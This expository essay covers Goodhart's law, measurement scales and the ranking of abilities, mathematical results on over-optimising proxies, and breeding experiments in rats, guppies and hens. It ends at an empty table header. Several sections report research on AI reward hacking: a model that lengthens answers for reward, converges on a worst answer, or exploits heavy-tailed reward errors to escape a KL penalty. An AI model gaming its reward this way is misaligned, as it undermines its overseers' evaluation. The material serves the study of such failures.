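# Optimising a single metric and ranking minds on one scale

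## What it means to judge a complex thing by one number

Suppose a magazine ranks cars only by top speed. Engineers can measure top speed precisely, and it has some connection with what buyers want, since a fast car usually has a good engine. But the ranking leaves out braking distance, fuel consumption, price, number of seats and the chance that a crash kills the driver. While manufacturers ignore the magazine, the worst result is a few bad purchases. Once they design for the ranking, engineers lower the roof to cut air resistance until no adult fits in the back, and they install a bigger engine even though it uses more fuel.

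Judging cars by a single number raises two problems that are easy to confuse. The first is what happens to cars when people optimise that number as far as possible. The second is whether cars can be ranked from worse to better on a single scale at all. Both problems also arise for intelligence. Psychologists score people on intelligence tests, biologists compare the cleverness of crows and apes, and companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) score each new model and try to make the next one score higher.

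### Metrics, targets and proxies

A *metric* is a number, such as a car's top speed or a city's murder rate, that people use to represent some property of a system. The same number becomes a *target* when someone tries to raise or lower it. *Optimisation* means repeatedly looking for changes that move a target in the desired direction. Examples include an engineer testing designs in a wind tunnel, a farmer breeding only from the cows that give the most milk, and a computer program adjusting an AI model thousands of times and keeping the changes that raise its score.

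People often can't measure a goal directly, so they use a *proxy*, a metric that stands in for it. School tests, for example, are a proxy for education. In *Measuring Up*, the education researcher Koretz (2011) gives two reasons why they fall short. Some goals of education, such as the motivation to learn or the ability to work in groups, do not suit large-scale testing. Even in mathematics or reading, examiners estimate a pupil's command of a very large field from a small sample of behaviour. Someone can exploit either gap to get a higher score without learning more.

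### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The best-known statement about targets came from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks wanted to control inflation and looked for something easier to steer. Each chose a measure of the money supply, generally the one that had shown the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, noticed that the breakdown seemed worst for whichever measure a country had chosen as its target. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he recalls telling a conference in Sydney that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia held the conference in July 1975 and printed his papers the following year.

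Goodhart meant his law as a "humorous, throwaway line" and says it rested on limited observation, with no deeper analysis. There are also other possible explanations for what he observed. He mentions the oil shock and the other upheavals of 1973–74, which would have disturbed the statistical relationships anyway. Selection may also have played a part. If a bank picks the series with the best past fit out of several, that fit is probably partly luck and should weaken somewhat even if nobody applies any pressure. The line stuck because of the mechanism behind it. People adjust their behaviour when the rules change, and the officials who set a target have their own reasons to report that they have met it.

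*Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) gives a simple classroom example. A teacher notices that pupils who ask questions learn more, and announces that part of the grade will depend on the number of questions asked. Pupils now ask questions for the grade, including pointless ones that take time from the lesson. The old correlation was real, but it held because curious pupils asked questions, and the new rule gives everyone else a reason to ask them too.

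Goodhart's law is the observation that a metric tends to lose its link with the goal once it becomes a target. Most people know it in the wording of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, which FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, an entry in an open-science glossary, dates to 1997: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Neither wording mentions damage to the goal, and the law would hold even if progress towards the goal were unaffected and only the number became useless.

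The social scientist Donald Campbell argued in *Assessing the impact of planned social change* (1979) that the more people rely on a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it tends to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it should monitor. He gave the example of some American police departments that came under pressure over their clearance rate, the share of crimes they solved. Officers could raise the rate by failing to record complaints, which made the statistic less accurate. They could also distort the justice system itself by bargaining with a burglar caught in the act, who got a lighter sentence the more unsolved burglaries he confessed to. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick, whose fieldwork Campbell drew on, believed that in many cases the burglar was confessing to crimes he had not committed.

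Campbell called his own evidence "predominantly anecdotal" and named exceptions, including the American cost-of-living index, which seemed fairly resistant to distortion even though it already influenced political decisions. "Law" is therefore a strong word for the tendency he and Goodhart found, since some institutions manage to resist it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) also divides this tendency into several separate ways in which heavy reliance on a metric can fail.

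### What the numbers on a scale mean

A number can mislead even before anyone makes it a target, because readers infer more from it than it contains. The psychologist Stevens set out the standard classification of scales in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). The classification is easiest to explain with temperature.

Someone without a thermometer puts a hand in each of three baths and labels them 1, 2 and 3 from coolest to hottest. These labels form an *ordinal scale*, which shows only order. The labels 1, 2 and 10 would give the same information, so the differences between labels have no fixed size, and any average depends on which labels were chosen. The coolest and hottest baths average 2 with the first set of labels, the same as the middle bath, but 5.5 with the second, far above it. If the true temperatures are 20, 38 and 40 °C, the average of the coolest and hottest is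 30 °C, well below the middle bath.

A Celsius thermometer gives an *interval scale*, on which equal differences in score mean equal differences in the thing measured. The step from 10 to 20 °C is as large as the step from 20 to 30 °C, and in Fahrenheit both steps are 18 degrees. But the ratio between two temperatures changes with the scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* warns against thinking that an object at 60 °C is twice as hot as one at 30 °C, because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary. In Fahrenheit the same objects are at 140 and 86 degrees, a ratio of about 1.6.

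The Kelvin scale starts from absolute zero, which makes it a *ratio scale*, one on which "twice as much" is meaningful. The two objects are at about 333 and 303 kelvin, so the hotter one is about 10% hotter.

Stevens thought that psychologists assess intelligence "on ordinal scales which try to approximate interval scales". If that is right, "Anna is more intelligent than Ben" may be sound, while "the gap between Anna and Ben is twice the gap between Ben and Carl" has no clear meaning, and "twice as intelligent" is even less meaningful. Stevens considered averaging ordinal scores strictly improper, but he conceded that it often leads to fruitful results and saw no point in banning it. *On measurement scales neither ordinal nor interval* (Larroulet Philippi, 2021) deals with scales that fit neither class. Somebody might know, for instance, that one gap is larger than another without being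 able to say by how much.

### Ranking things that have several qualities

All three kinds of scale put everything in a single line. Mathematicians call such a ranking a *total order*, which means that for any two items, either one ranks above the other or they tie. Comparing items on several qualities doesn't guarantee such a ranking. Here are three invented agents with scores for two abilities.

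| Agent | Arithmetic | Navigation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 8 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 8 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

A and B each beat C on both abilities. We can't rank A against B from the scores alone, because A is better at arithmetic and B is better at navigation. This is a *partial order*, a ranking in which some pairs cannot be ranked against each other.

The rule here is *Pareto dominance*, under which one agent dominates another if it is at least as good in every ability and better in at least one. In symbols, x dominates y when xᵢ ≥ yᵢ for every ability i and xⱼ > yⱼ for some ability j. The idea goes back to the economist Vilfredo Pareto, in 1896 according to *Multi-and many-objective optimization*, a review of methods for designing drugs. Chemists face the same difficulty when they compare candidate molecules. The rule is appealing because, as *A tutorial on multiobjective optimization* notes, it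 allows a comparison without any additional information about preferences, so nobody has to decide which ability matters more.

To rank A against B, someone has to decide how much each ability counts. Let w be the weight on arithmetic and 1 − w the weight on navigation. A then scores 5 + 3w overall and B scores 8 − 3w, so A wins if w is above one half and B wins if it is below. C scores 4 whatever the weight, so its last place follows from the agents' scores alone, while the order of A and B also depends on the choice of w.

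Ordinal scores make the problem worse. If the navigation scores give only order, an examiner could replace B's 8 with a 6 or a 20. With equal weights, A beats B in the first case (6.5 against 5.5) and loses by a wide margin in the second (6.5 against 12.5). Weights mean little when the size of the units is arbitrary. Dominance is unaffected because it depends only on order.

Beings with many abilities can seldom be ranked by dominance, which requires one to be at least as good as the other at everything. If the abilities were statistically independent, the chance that one of two randomly chosen agents dominates the other would be 2 × (½)ᵏ for k abilities, which is one in two for two abilities and one in 512 for ten. Correlation between the abilities slows this decline but does not stop it. If the abilities are normally distributed and every pair correlates at 0.5, the chance is 2/(k + 1),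 about 18% for ten abilities and 2% for a hundred. Correlation does, however, make a single number more useful as a summary. When agents who are good at one thing tend to be good at the rest, the agent with the higher average is usually ahead on most of the list, and moderate changes in the weights seldom reverse the order. People's scores on different mental tests do correlate like this, and psychologists summarise the pattern in a single statistical dimension, the general factor. A single scale can therefore be useful even for a long list of abilities, depending on how strongly they correlate in the population being ranked.

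### Two claims that can stand or fall separately

The *optimisation claim* is that pushing one measurable property of a complex system as far as it will go damages the properties left out. The *measurement claim* is that intelligence has too many dimensions for people, animals and machines to be placed on one scale. Writers often argue for both claims together, but neither implies the other.

A child who wants a day off school can hold a thermometer against a lamp to fake a fever. Temperature is about as good a single dimension as science has, with a ratio scale and a theory behind it, yet the reading can still be misleading. Intelligence could be one real quantity too, but tests would still only be proxies for it, and a candidate who had memorised the answers would score well without being any cleverer. The optimisation claim would therefore stand even if the measurement claim were completely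 refuted.

A car has many qualities that do not reduce to one, but pursuing a single target can improve several of them for a while. An engineer who smooths the body of a boxy car to raise its top speed also cuts its fuel consumption. Manheim criticises metrics but also credits them with improvements in business, medicine and education. *Against proxy*, a philosophy paper, points out that proxies let people make decisions when their true values are too complicated to measure. It asks under what conditions maximising a proxy leads to bad outcomes, which seems the right question. The case against a single target depends largely on pushing it "as far as it will go". Lowering the car's roof becomes a problem when the passengers no longer have enough headroom, and an engineer who stops before then has done no harm. Defenders of single targets can accept the claim about extremes and reply that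 sensible people stop early.

Both claims apply when intelligence is itself the target. Suppose a company sets out to raise one number that it calls the intelligence of its AI model. If the measurement claim is true, that number gives weight to some abilities and omits others, and optimising it could damage the omitted ones. The best reply is that abilities are correlated, so raising the common dimension should raise them all. That may be correct, especially if one underlying cause produces the correlation. But the correlation is an observed statistical regularity of the kind Goodhart had in mind, and it may hold among uncoached test-takers but fail in a system built to score well. Even if intelligence did prove to be a single quantity, it would not include honesty, caution or running costs.

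The optimisation claim and the measurement claim rest on different evidence. For the optimisation claim, theorems establish what follows from stated assumptions, but not whether a school or an AI model satisfies them. In breeding and training experiments, researchers apply the pressure themselves and watch what else changes, so they can identify causes, though only for the animals or models they used. Observations of institutions involve real people and real stakes, but much else changes at the same time, as it did for the central banks of the 1970s. The evidence for the measurement claim comes mainly from studies of test scores, which can show how many statistical dimensions describe a given set of tests in a given group, but not what the tests never sampled or whether the intervals between scores are equal. Whether "more intelligent" has any meaning when comparing a bat with a chess program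 is partly a conceptual question, so scores alone cannot settle it. A few experiments bear on both claims: when training on one ability lowers another, the result is evidence of damage and also evidence that the two abilities can vary separately.

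## Mathematical results on maximising one measured quantity

Suppose an employee divides ten units of effort between two qualities of a product, m and q, and the employer can measure only m. Let the product's value be √m + √q, so that each extra unit of either quality adds less than the one before. The employee starts with m = 1 and q = 9, for a value of 4. Then the employer starts paying for m. As the employee shifts effort from q to m, the value rises to 4.47 at (5, 5), then falls back to 4 at (9, 1). At (10, 0) it is 3.16, lower than before the employer paid for m, even though m has risen at every step.

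The value peaks where one more unit of m is worth as much as the unit of q it replaces. A different value function may have no such peak. If the value were m + q, every split would be worth 10 and the target would do no harm. If it were 2m + q, the employee should put everything into m. For a target to help at first and then do harm, m and q must therefore draw on a shared resource, so that more m means less q, and have diminishing returns, so that the last remaining units of q are worth more than the last units added to m.

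### Proxies that leave out something valuable

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. A constraint, such as limited time or money, prevents all of them from rising together. The person gives a machine a proxy built from only some of the attributes, and the machine raises the proxy as far as the constraint allows. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, so the process would not have settled.

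The lowest possible value may be tolerable. In the effort example, q cannot go below zero, so the damage stops at 3.16. For unlimited damage, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very far. For any given level of utility, the set of feasible states that are at least that good must also be compact, which here means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Under these conditions, the machine eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level, whatever algorithm it uses. Compactness is both necessary and sufficient for this guarantee. Without it, some incomplete proxy exists that a machine can maximise while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level. When the set is compact, the usual reason is diminishing returns.

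Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content feed whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and because users have limited attention, the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The best feed has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality, the machine ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. When the feed starts with high diversity and well-being, total value first rises and then falls below its starting level. The same happens for every other pair of attributes.

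These are strong assumptions. The proxy ignores the omitted attributes completely, nobody ever changes it, and the machine never stops. Relaxing them helps a great deal. If the machine can hold every omitted attribute at its starting value, each gain in the proxy is a real gain, but somebody must first identify those attributes, which are numerous and mostly unknown. The person can also replace the proxy from time to time. If the machine wastes no resources, a proxy made of whatever currently matters most per unit of resource improves things for a while. In the effort example, m matters most per unit of resource at (1, 9), so the employer is right to reward it at first and should change the target at (5, 5).

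### Rewards for people with several tasks

An employer who knows a metric is incomplete can also choose how strongly to reward it. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, work out how strong the reward should be. One of their examples is the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and writing in order to drill the basic skills that the tests measured.

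In the model, a teacher chooses how much effort to put into each task, weighing pay against the personal cost of the effort. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for each unit of measured performance. Suppose the employer can measure basic skills without error and cannot measure the other skills at all. As long as the teacher does some of both, the best bonus is

bonus = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

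Here B₁ is the value to the employer of another unit of effort on basic skills, and B₂ is the value of another unit on the other skills. The C terms are second derivatives of the teacher's cost of effort, and their ratio is the amount of effort on the other skills that each extra unit on basic skills displaces. If B₁ and B₂ are both 1, the best bonus is 0.5 when each unit of effort on basic skills displaces half a unit on the other skills, and zero when it displaces a full unit. If effort on basic skills instead makes the other teaching easier, so that each unit adds 0.2 units of effort on the other skills, the best bonus is 1.2, which is more than the effort on basic skills alone is worth. Noise in the test scores lowers the best bonus for a teacher who dislikes risk.

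Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a stronger result about a homeowner who hires a builder. The homeowner can check whether the work finishes on time but cannot measure courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless if any of these is missing. They assume that the builder is content to work a certain number of hours without a bonus and finds an hour equally tiring whichever task it goes to. Under a fixed wage, the builder doesn't mind how those hours are split and will follow instructions. Even a tiny bonus for speed makes an hour of hurrying pay better than an hour of care, so the builder puts every hour into hurrying. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even for a builder who is indifferent to risk. This conclusion depends heavily on the two kinds of work being perfect substitutes. If hurrying became more tiring the longer it went on, a small bonus would shift only some of the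 hours.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that employers do best to put the easily measured tasks into one job, with strong incentives, and the rest into another. They point to fast-food chains, where franchisees keep at least 90% of sales revenue after royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit incentive pay. Their explanation is that a franchisee also owns the restaurant's long-term value and so has a reason to look after it, which a salaried manager on a sales bonus would lack. The pattern fits the model, but other differences between owners and managers could also produce it.

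*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies this theory to AI, on the grounds that the metric's structure is unusually transparent there. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) describes a proof along these lines by Wang and Huang that an agent optimising an evaluation with a finite number of dimensions must invest less than the ideal amount in any quality the evaluation omits. This does not imply that the omitted quality ends up lower than it was before training, which would require the further assumptions of a trade-off theorem.

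### Four ways for a metric and a goal to come apart

So far the metric has accurately measured part of the goal. A metric can also measure the whole goal inaccurately, and then it can fail even without competition for effort. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways this can happen, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

*Regressional Goodhart* is selection on noise. Let a job applicant's test score be true ability plus an error, where both are normally distributed around zero with equal variance and are independent of each other. An applicant who scores 4 then has an expected ability of 2, because on average half of any score is luck. In general, expected ability is

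score × Var(ability) / (Var(ability) + Var(error))

Manheim and Garrabrant regard this shortfall as unavoidable with any inexact metric. But an applicant who scores 6 has an expected ability of 3, so stricter selection still finds better people, even if they are less able than their scores suggest. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which uses the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, recommends Bayesian correction. The employer would shrink each score towards the average, and shrink noisier scores more. This corrects the employer's expectations, but it can change the ranking only if some scores are noisier than others. For example, an applicant who scores 3 on a better test, with one fifth of the error variance, has an expected ability of 2.5 and should get the job ahead of the one who scored 4 on the original test.

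*Extremal Goodhart* occurs when optimisation pushes the metric outside the range in which people observed its relationship with the goal. Suppose the true relationship is G = M − M²/100, and all past data lie between M = 0 and M = 10. The goal is 9 at M = 10, so a straight line fits the data well. But the goal peaks at 25 when M = 50 and falls to zero at M = 100. The relationship can also change abruptly. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low in winds above their design limit. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* treats regressional and extremal failures as mistakes that people should be able to avoid. That seems optimistic for extremal failures. *Embedded Agency* points out that they are hard to anticipate because the system's behaviour changes sharply outside the familiar range.

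In *causal Goodhart*, the optimiser's own intervention breaks the link between the metric and the goal. A company may choose a windy valley for its windmills and then build so many that they slow the wind. A metric may also share a cause with the goal without contributing to it. In an example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), informative answers tend to be long, and an AI model rewarded for length will write longer answers that are no better. Similarly, pupils may ask pointless questions to get a better grade.

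*Adversarial Goodhart* involves someone with different goals, such as Campbell's police officers with their clearance rates. In the standard story, which may not be true, British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed them. This kind of Goodhart effect is the hardest to treat statistically, because adversaries look for the errors that benefit them most, whereas noise has a distribution that can be estimated in advance.

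### Rare, very large errors

The shortfall of one half in the applicant example depends on normally distributed errors, and normal distributions produce hardly any extreme values. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of a value above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x as x grows. For example, an error might exceed x with probability 1/x³, for x above 1. Such an error exceeds 6 about once in 216 cases, while a normally distributed ability with variance 1 exceeds 6 about once in a billion. Someone who scores well above 6 on a test with this kind of error therefore almost certainly has ordinary ability and a very large error.

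*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two theorems about selecting on a score that measures a true value with some error. Both assume that the error is independent of the true value. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, then as the required score rises, the expected true value of those who reach it approaches the population average, which is what picking at random would give. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value of those selected grows without limit as the required score rises.

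They also examine a common safeguard. Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning, which makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely, and subtract a penalty for departing from the original model. The penalty is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Suppose a model gives answers with scores above some very high number t with probability 10/t, and otherwise answers as before. Its average score rises by about 10 or more, whatever t is. If such answers originally had probability 1/t³, the KL divergence is about 0.15 for t = 1,000 and 0.0003 for t = 1,000,000. By making the high scores rarer and more extreme, the model keeps the gain in average score and incurs almost no penalty, while its typical answer is no better than before. This does not work with normally distributed scores, because very high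 scores are so rare in the original model that the penalty grows with t.

Kwa and colleagues prove that such models exist, but acknowledge that training might not find them. Their measurements of two open reward models, which supply the scores, were also consistent with light tails.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study several other combinations of goal and error. They call Goodhart's law *weak* when further optimisation is useless and *strong* when it is harmful. These are their main cases. The goal and the error are independent of each other in every row except the last.

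| Goal | Error | Effect of ever stricter selection on the goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | Normal | Keeps rising, though the score becomes a poor guide among the very top candidates |
| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Rises, then stays level |
| Between 0 and 1 | Power law (heavy-tailed) | Rises, then falls back to the average of all candidates |
| Power law, heavier tail than the error | Power law | Keeps rising, and the score becomes an almost perfect guide |
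| No lower limit | Heavier tail for worse candidates | Falls without limit |

Heavy tails in the error can therefore be harmless if the goal's tails are heavier still. The table also shows that when goal and error are independent, selection at worst produces no gain. The selected candidate can be worse than average only if the error is related to the goal, as in the last row, or if there is a trade-off like the one between m and q.

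Even when a metric correlates highly with the goal, selecting only the top scorers can be unsafe if the errors follow a power law. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rule of thumb for how strict selection can safely be in this case. With a correlation of 0.9, an employer should take at least the top 49% of candidates, and with 0.99 at least the top 14%. Taking only the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. Under their corresponding rule for normal errors, a correlation of 0.99 is enough to safely pick roughly one candidate in 50 billion.

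El-Mhamdi and Hoang also ran a toy simulation comparing 100,000 recommendation algorithms for a user whose taste drifts towards whatever the user has already seen. The metric underestimated this drift but had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's actual satisfaction. The algorithm that did best on the metric had a satisfaction score of 986, while the best available algorithm scored 56,539. They do not consider this compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows that an ordinary-looking feedback loop can produce the heavy-tailed errors in their theorems.

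### When the error depends on the goal

Independence is the least realistic assumption in these results, since whatever makes an answer bad may also be what fools the metric. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop it. For normal distributions little changes. If a is the variance of the goal, b that of the error and c their covariance, the expected goal among candidates with scores above a high threshold m is about

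m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

When the variances are equal, this is half the threshold regardless of the covariance, as in the applicant example. The numerator a + c is the covariance between the metric and the goal, so a normally distributed proxy that starts out positively correlated with the goal never becomes harmful, however hard anyone selects on it.

With heavy-tailed errors, the dependence between the error and the goal matters far more. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which large errors occur mainly when the goal is close to its minimum of zero, so selecting on the metric drives the goal to that minimum. Surprisingly, this happens faster when the error's tail is lighter, because an error of a given size is then rarer and implies an even lower value of the goal. The error's tail alone is therefore not enough to predict the damage.

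*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example that does not depend on the tails of a distribution. An AI model can give three answers, whose true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is a weighted mix of acceptability and an irrelevant feature. The worst answer has so much of this feature that it earns the highest reward. The untrained model rarely gives that answer, and reward and acceptability are positively correlated across its usual output, so anyone who validated the reward on that output would have found it informative. As optimisation gets stronger, the model converges on the worst answer alone, and its average acceptability falls to 0.4, lower than before training.

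*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about what people want. It also proves a more hopeful result, called "Goldilocks' Law". For any amount of information, however small, some proxy improves on the present situation if people restrict the agent's capabilities enough, provided that some of the things an uninformed agent might do are better than others. The proof establishes that a safe level of capability exists but gives no practical way to find it.

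### When one target is harmless

Maximising a single metric is safe if the metric is close to the goal for every available option. If the two never differ by more than d, the option with the highest metric is at most 2d worse than the best option, because the metric may overstate the first by d and understate the second by d. Accuracy on average is not enough, because optimisation favours options whose value the metric overstates. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) analyses a method in which an AI model writes several answers and a program keeps the one that a scoring model rates highest. The paper's bound on the loss also grows with the scoring model's largest error.

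Optimising one target also does no harm when the unmeasured qualities do not compete with it. They may use separate resources, or improve along with the metric, as when drilling basic skills makes other teaching easier. Where they do compete, fixed limits can protect them. If the employer in the effort example could guarantee q ≥ 5, an employee paid for m would stop at (5, 5).

When large errors are possible, limiting the strength of optimisation helps. The essay *catastrophic goodhart in rl with kl penalty* proposes a cap on how much more likely any action may become, which still increases true value when errors are heavy-tailed. If the cap is tenfold, an answer that the original model gives once in a million times can appear at most once in 100,000. Choosing the best of n answers also imposes this kind of limit, since no answer can become more than n times as likely. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic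 Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that best-of-n selection avoids the severe failure of the KL penalty for a class of moderately heavy tails. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) ties the safe strength of selection to the tail of the proxy's scores, which it models separately for each prompt.

The theorems therefore support the defence that sensible people stop early, but they also show why stopping is difficult. The employer in the effort example sees only m, which climbs steadily from 1 to 10, and nothing in those figures shows that 5 is the point to stop. To know when to stop, the employer needs some information about q, even if only from an occasional inspection. The same essay suggests that most everyday metrics survive because people notice when they stop working and revise them. More information about the goal also takes work to collect. *Revisiting scaling laws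 for reward optimization* (2026) examines how much true improvement a given number of human comparisons between answers can support, and treats this limit as separate from how far a model moves away from its starting point.

### From theorems to real systems

It is hard to check whether a real system meets the assumptions of these theorems. Majka and El-Mhamdi note that in real settings people can observe neither the goal nor the discrepancy directly. The tail of the error is especially hard to study because ordinary samples almost never include cases from it. A chatbot with a maximum answer length has a finite number of possible answers, so its scores cannot strictly be heavy-tailed. The relevant question is whether they resemble a heavy tail over the range that training can reach.

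Many of the theorems also describe a limit, and practical optimisation may stop long before it. In one example from El-Mhamdi and Hoang, where goal and error both follow power laws and the error's tail is heavier, the metric becomes harmful only when selection is as strict as one candidate in about four million. An employer choosing from 200 applicants would not reach that point, but a program that tests billions of candidates could pass it quickly.

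In theory, optimisation should be safe when a metric's errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked light-tailed, yet earlier experiments with reward models had found that true performance fell under strong optimisation. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent of quality, and they give an example of how much that can matter. Suppose true value is normally distributed with a variance of 1. The metric has a normal error with a variance of 4 for candidates whose true value is between −1 and 1, and no error for other candidates. The metric is right on average at every level of true value, and its errors have light tails. But very high scores come far more often from ordinary candidates with large positive errors than from exceptional candidates, so under strong selection nearly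 all the winners have a true value of at most 1, however high their scores.

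## Breeding experiments that selected animals for one trait

Animal breeding is probably the most direct experimental test of the optimisation claim. A breeder measures one trait, lets only the highest-scoring animals reproduce, and repeats this for generations. Researchers can measure other traits along the way and compare the animals with an unselected line to see what would have happened without selection.

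### Rats that ran a maze well

In 1927 the psychologist Robert Tryon began breeding one line of rats that learned a maze quickly and another that learned it slowly. Hall (1951) describes the procedure in *The Genetics of Behavior*. Tryon started with 142 rats of mixed ancestry. Each rat ran 19 trials in a maze with 17 blind alleys, and its score was the total number of times it entered a blind alley. For eighteen generations Tryon mated the best rats of the best litters with each other, and did the same with the worst rats of the worst litters. A mechanical device put the rats into the maze and an electric recorder counted their errors, so nobody could bias the scores by handling the animals. By the seventh generation the two lines' scores hardly overlapped, and further selection changed little.

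Tryon called the lines "maze-bright" and "maze-dull", but the difference between them was narrower than a difference in general intelligence. The psychologist Krechevsky gave rats from both lines a series of choices with no correct answer and recorded which rules they tried. The brights tried mainly spatial rules, the dulls mainly visual ones, and unselected rats tried both about equally. In 1949 L. V. Searle compared the lines on a wide range of tasks. The brights did better in only some of the mazes. They were also keener on food, while the dulls were keener to escape from water. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a 2026 review of a later maze experiment, suggests that rats could have solved Tryon's maze by memorising a sequence of turns or by following the scent of earlier rats.

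Markowitz and Becker (1969), in *Superiority of "maze-dull" animals on visual tasks in an automated maze*, tested descendants of the "bright" and "dull" lines on choosing between a light and a dark compartment. The "dull" rats learned faster and made fewer errors, both when working for food and when avoiding a shock. In the food version, the two lines' scores did not overlap. The lines did equally well on a simple left-or-right problem. After about 60,000 trials with 100 rats, Markowitz and Becker recommended dropping the labels "bright" and "dull".

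These results are good evidence against ranking rats on one scale of intelligence, but weaker evidence that selection did damage. Tryon selected both lines, so the dulls may have gained visual ability without the brights losing any. He also had only one line of each kind, and in a small inbred line, chance can spread a gene to every animal even if it has nothing to do with the maze. In another pair of bright and dull lines, from McGill University, the brights' advantage depended on upbringing. Cooper and Zubek (1958), in *Effects of enriched and restricted early environments on the learning ability*, found that the dulls caught up with the brights when both grew up in cages full of objects, and that the brights did as badly as the dulls when both grew up in restricted surroundings.

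Hall's own experiment had a more striking side effect. He bred rats for high or low fearfulness, measured by how many days out of twelve a rat defecated or urinated in a brightly lit arena. After twelve generations, the fearful line averaged 10.4 days and the fearless line 1.7. When he and a colleague put pairs of males together in a cage, the 15 fearless rats started 326 attacks and the 15 fearful ones started 68. A breeder who wanted calm rats and looked only at the arena score would have ended up with rats that fought. Hall's experiment also had only one line of each kind, so chance could have contributed here too.

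### Guppies with larger brains

A Swedish experiment on guppies repeated the selection to deal with the problem of chance. According to *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency*, the researchers set up three separate populations of 75 breeding pairs and developed a large-brained and a small-brained line from each. They could weigh a brain only after the fish was dead, so they let each pair breed before killing it. They then bred the large-brained line from the offspring of the 30 pairs with the largest brains for their body length, and the small-brained line from the offspring of the 30 pairs with the smallest. *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish* reports that the lines differed in relative brain size by 9% after two generations and by 15.4% by the fifth.

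Large-brained females did better than small-brained ones in a learning task. The large-brained lines also had smaller guts, especially the males, and produced fewer offspring. A follow-up found that large-brained females grew more slowly when young and did not make up for their smaller guts by eating more or digesting better. Other side effects were favourable. *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* reports that large-brained females survived better, and *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* found that large-brained males had more developed sexual traits.

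The learning result is disputed. The biologists Healy and Rowe questioned whether the task showed that larger brains improve learning, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues defended that interpretation in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (2013). Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues later reported in *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search* (2014) that large-brained males learned the way through a maze to a female faster. But *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* found no difference in strategy among 96 females when the rewarded choice kept switching. The benefit therefore seems to depend on the task, even within one species, where the complications of comparing brain sizes across species don't arise.

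The experiment compared large-brained fish with small-brained fish, so part of the difference in gut size may come from small-brained fish growing larger guts. The drawbacks of a larger brain may therefore be smaller than they appear. But the three repetitions make it unlikely that the two groups' brain and gut sizes diverged by chance.

### Hens in shared cages

A hen in a crowded cage can lay more eggs by taking food from her cage-mates or pecking them, so a breeder who counts only each hen's own eggs may select the most aggressive birds. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* describes an experiment, begun in 1982, in which Muir housed each family of hens with the same father in one cage and kept or rejected the whole family based on the group's results. The criteria were survival and egg production, according to a companion paper by Craig and Muir (1996).

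Annual deaths in the shared cages fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, similar to the rate among unselected hens that lived alone. The experiment shows that selection can quickly improve welfare when the score includes the harm that animals do to each other. It does not show how much worse selection on individual performance would have been, because Muir did not breed a line that way for comparison.

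### Meat, milk and health

Farm animals have changed a great deal under commercial selection. Broilers, chickens raised for meat, gained about 10 grams a day in 1960 and 45 in 1996. The feed they needed for each kilogram of growth fell from 2.5 kilograms to 1.83. *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals* (Rauw, Kanis and colleagues, 1998) reviews more than 100 references on what else changed. Some of the larger differences follow.

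| Animals | Other trait | Selected for production | Comparison group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
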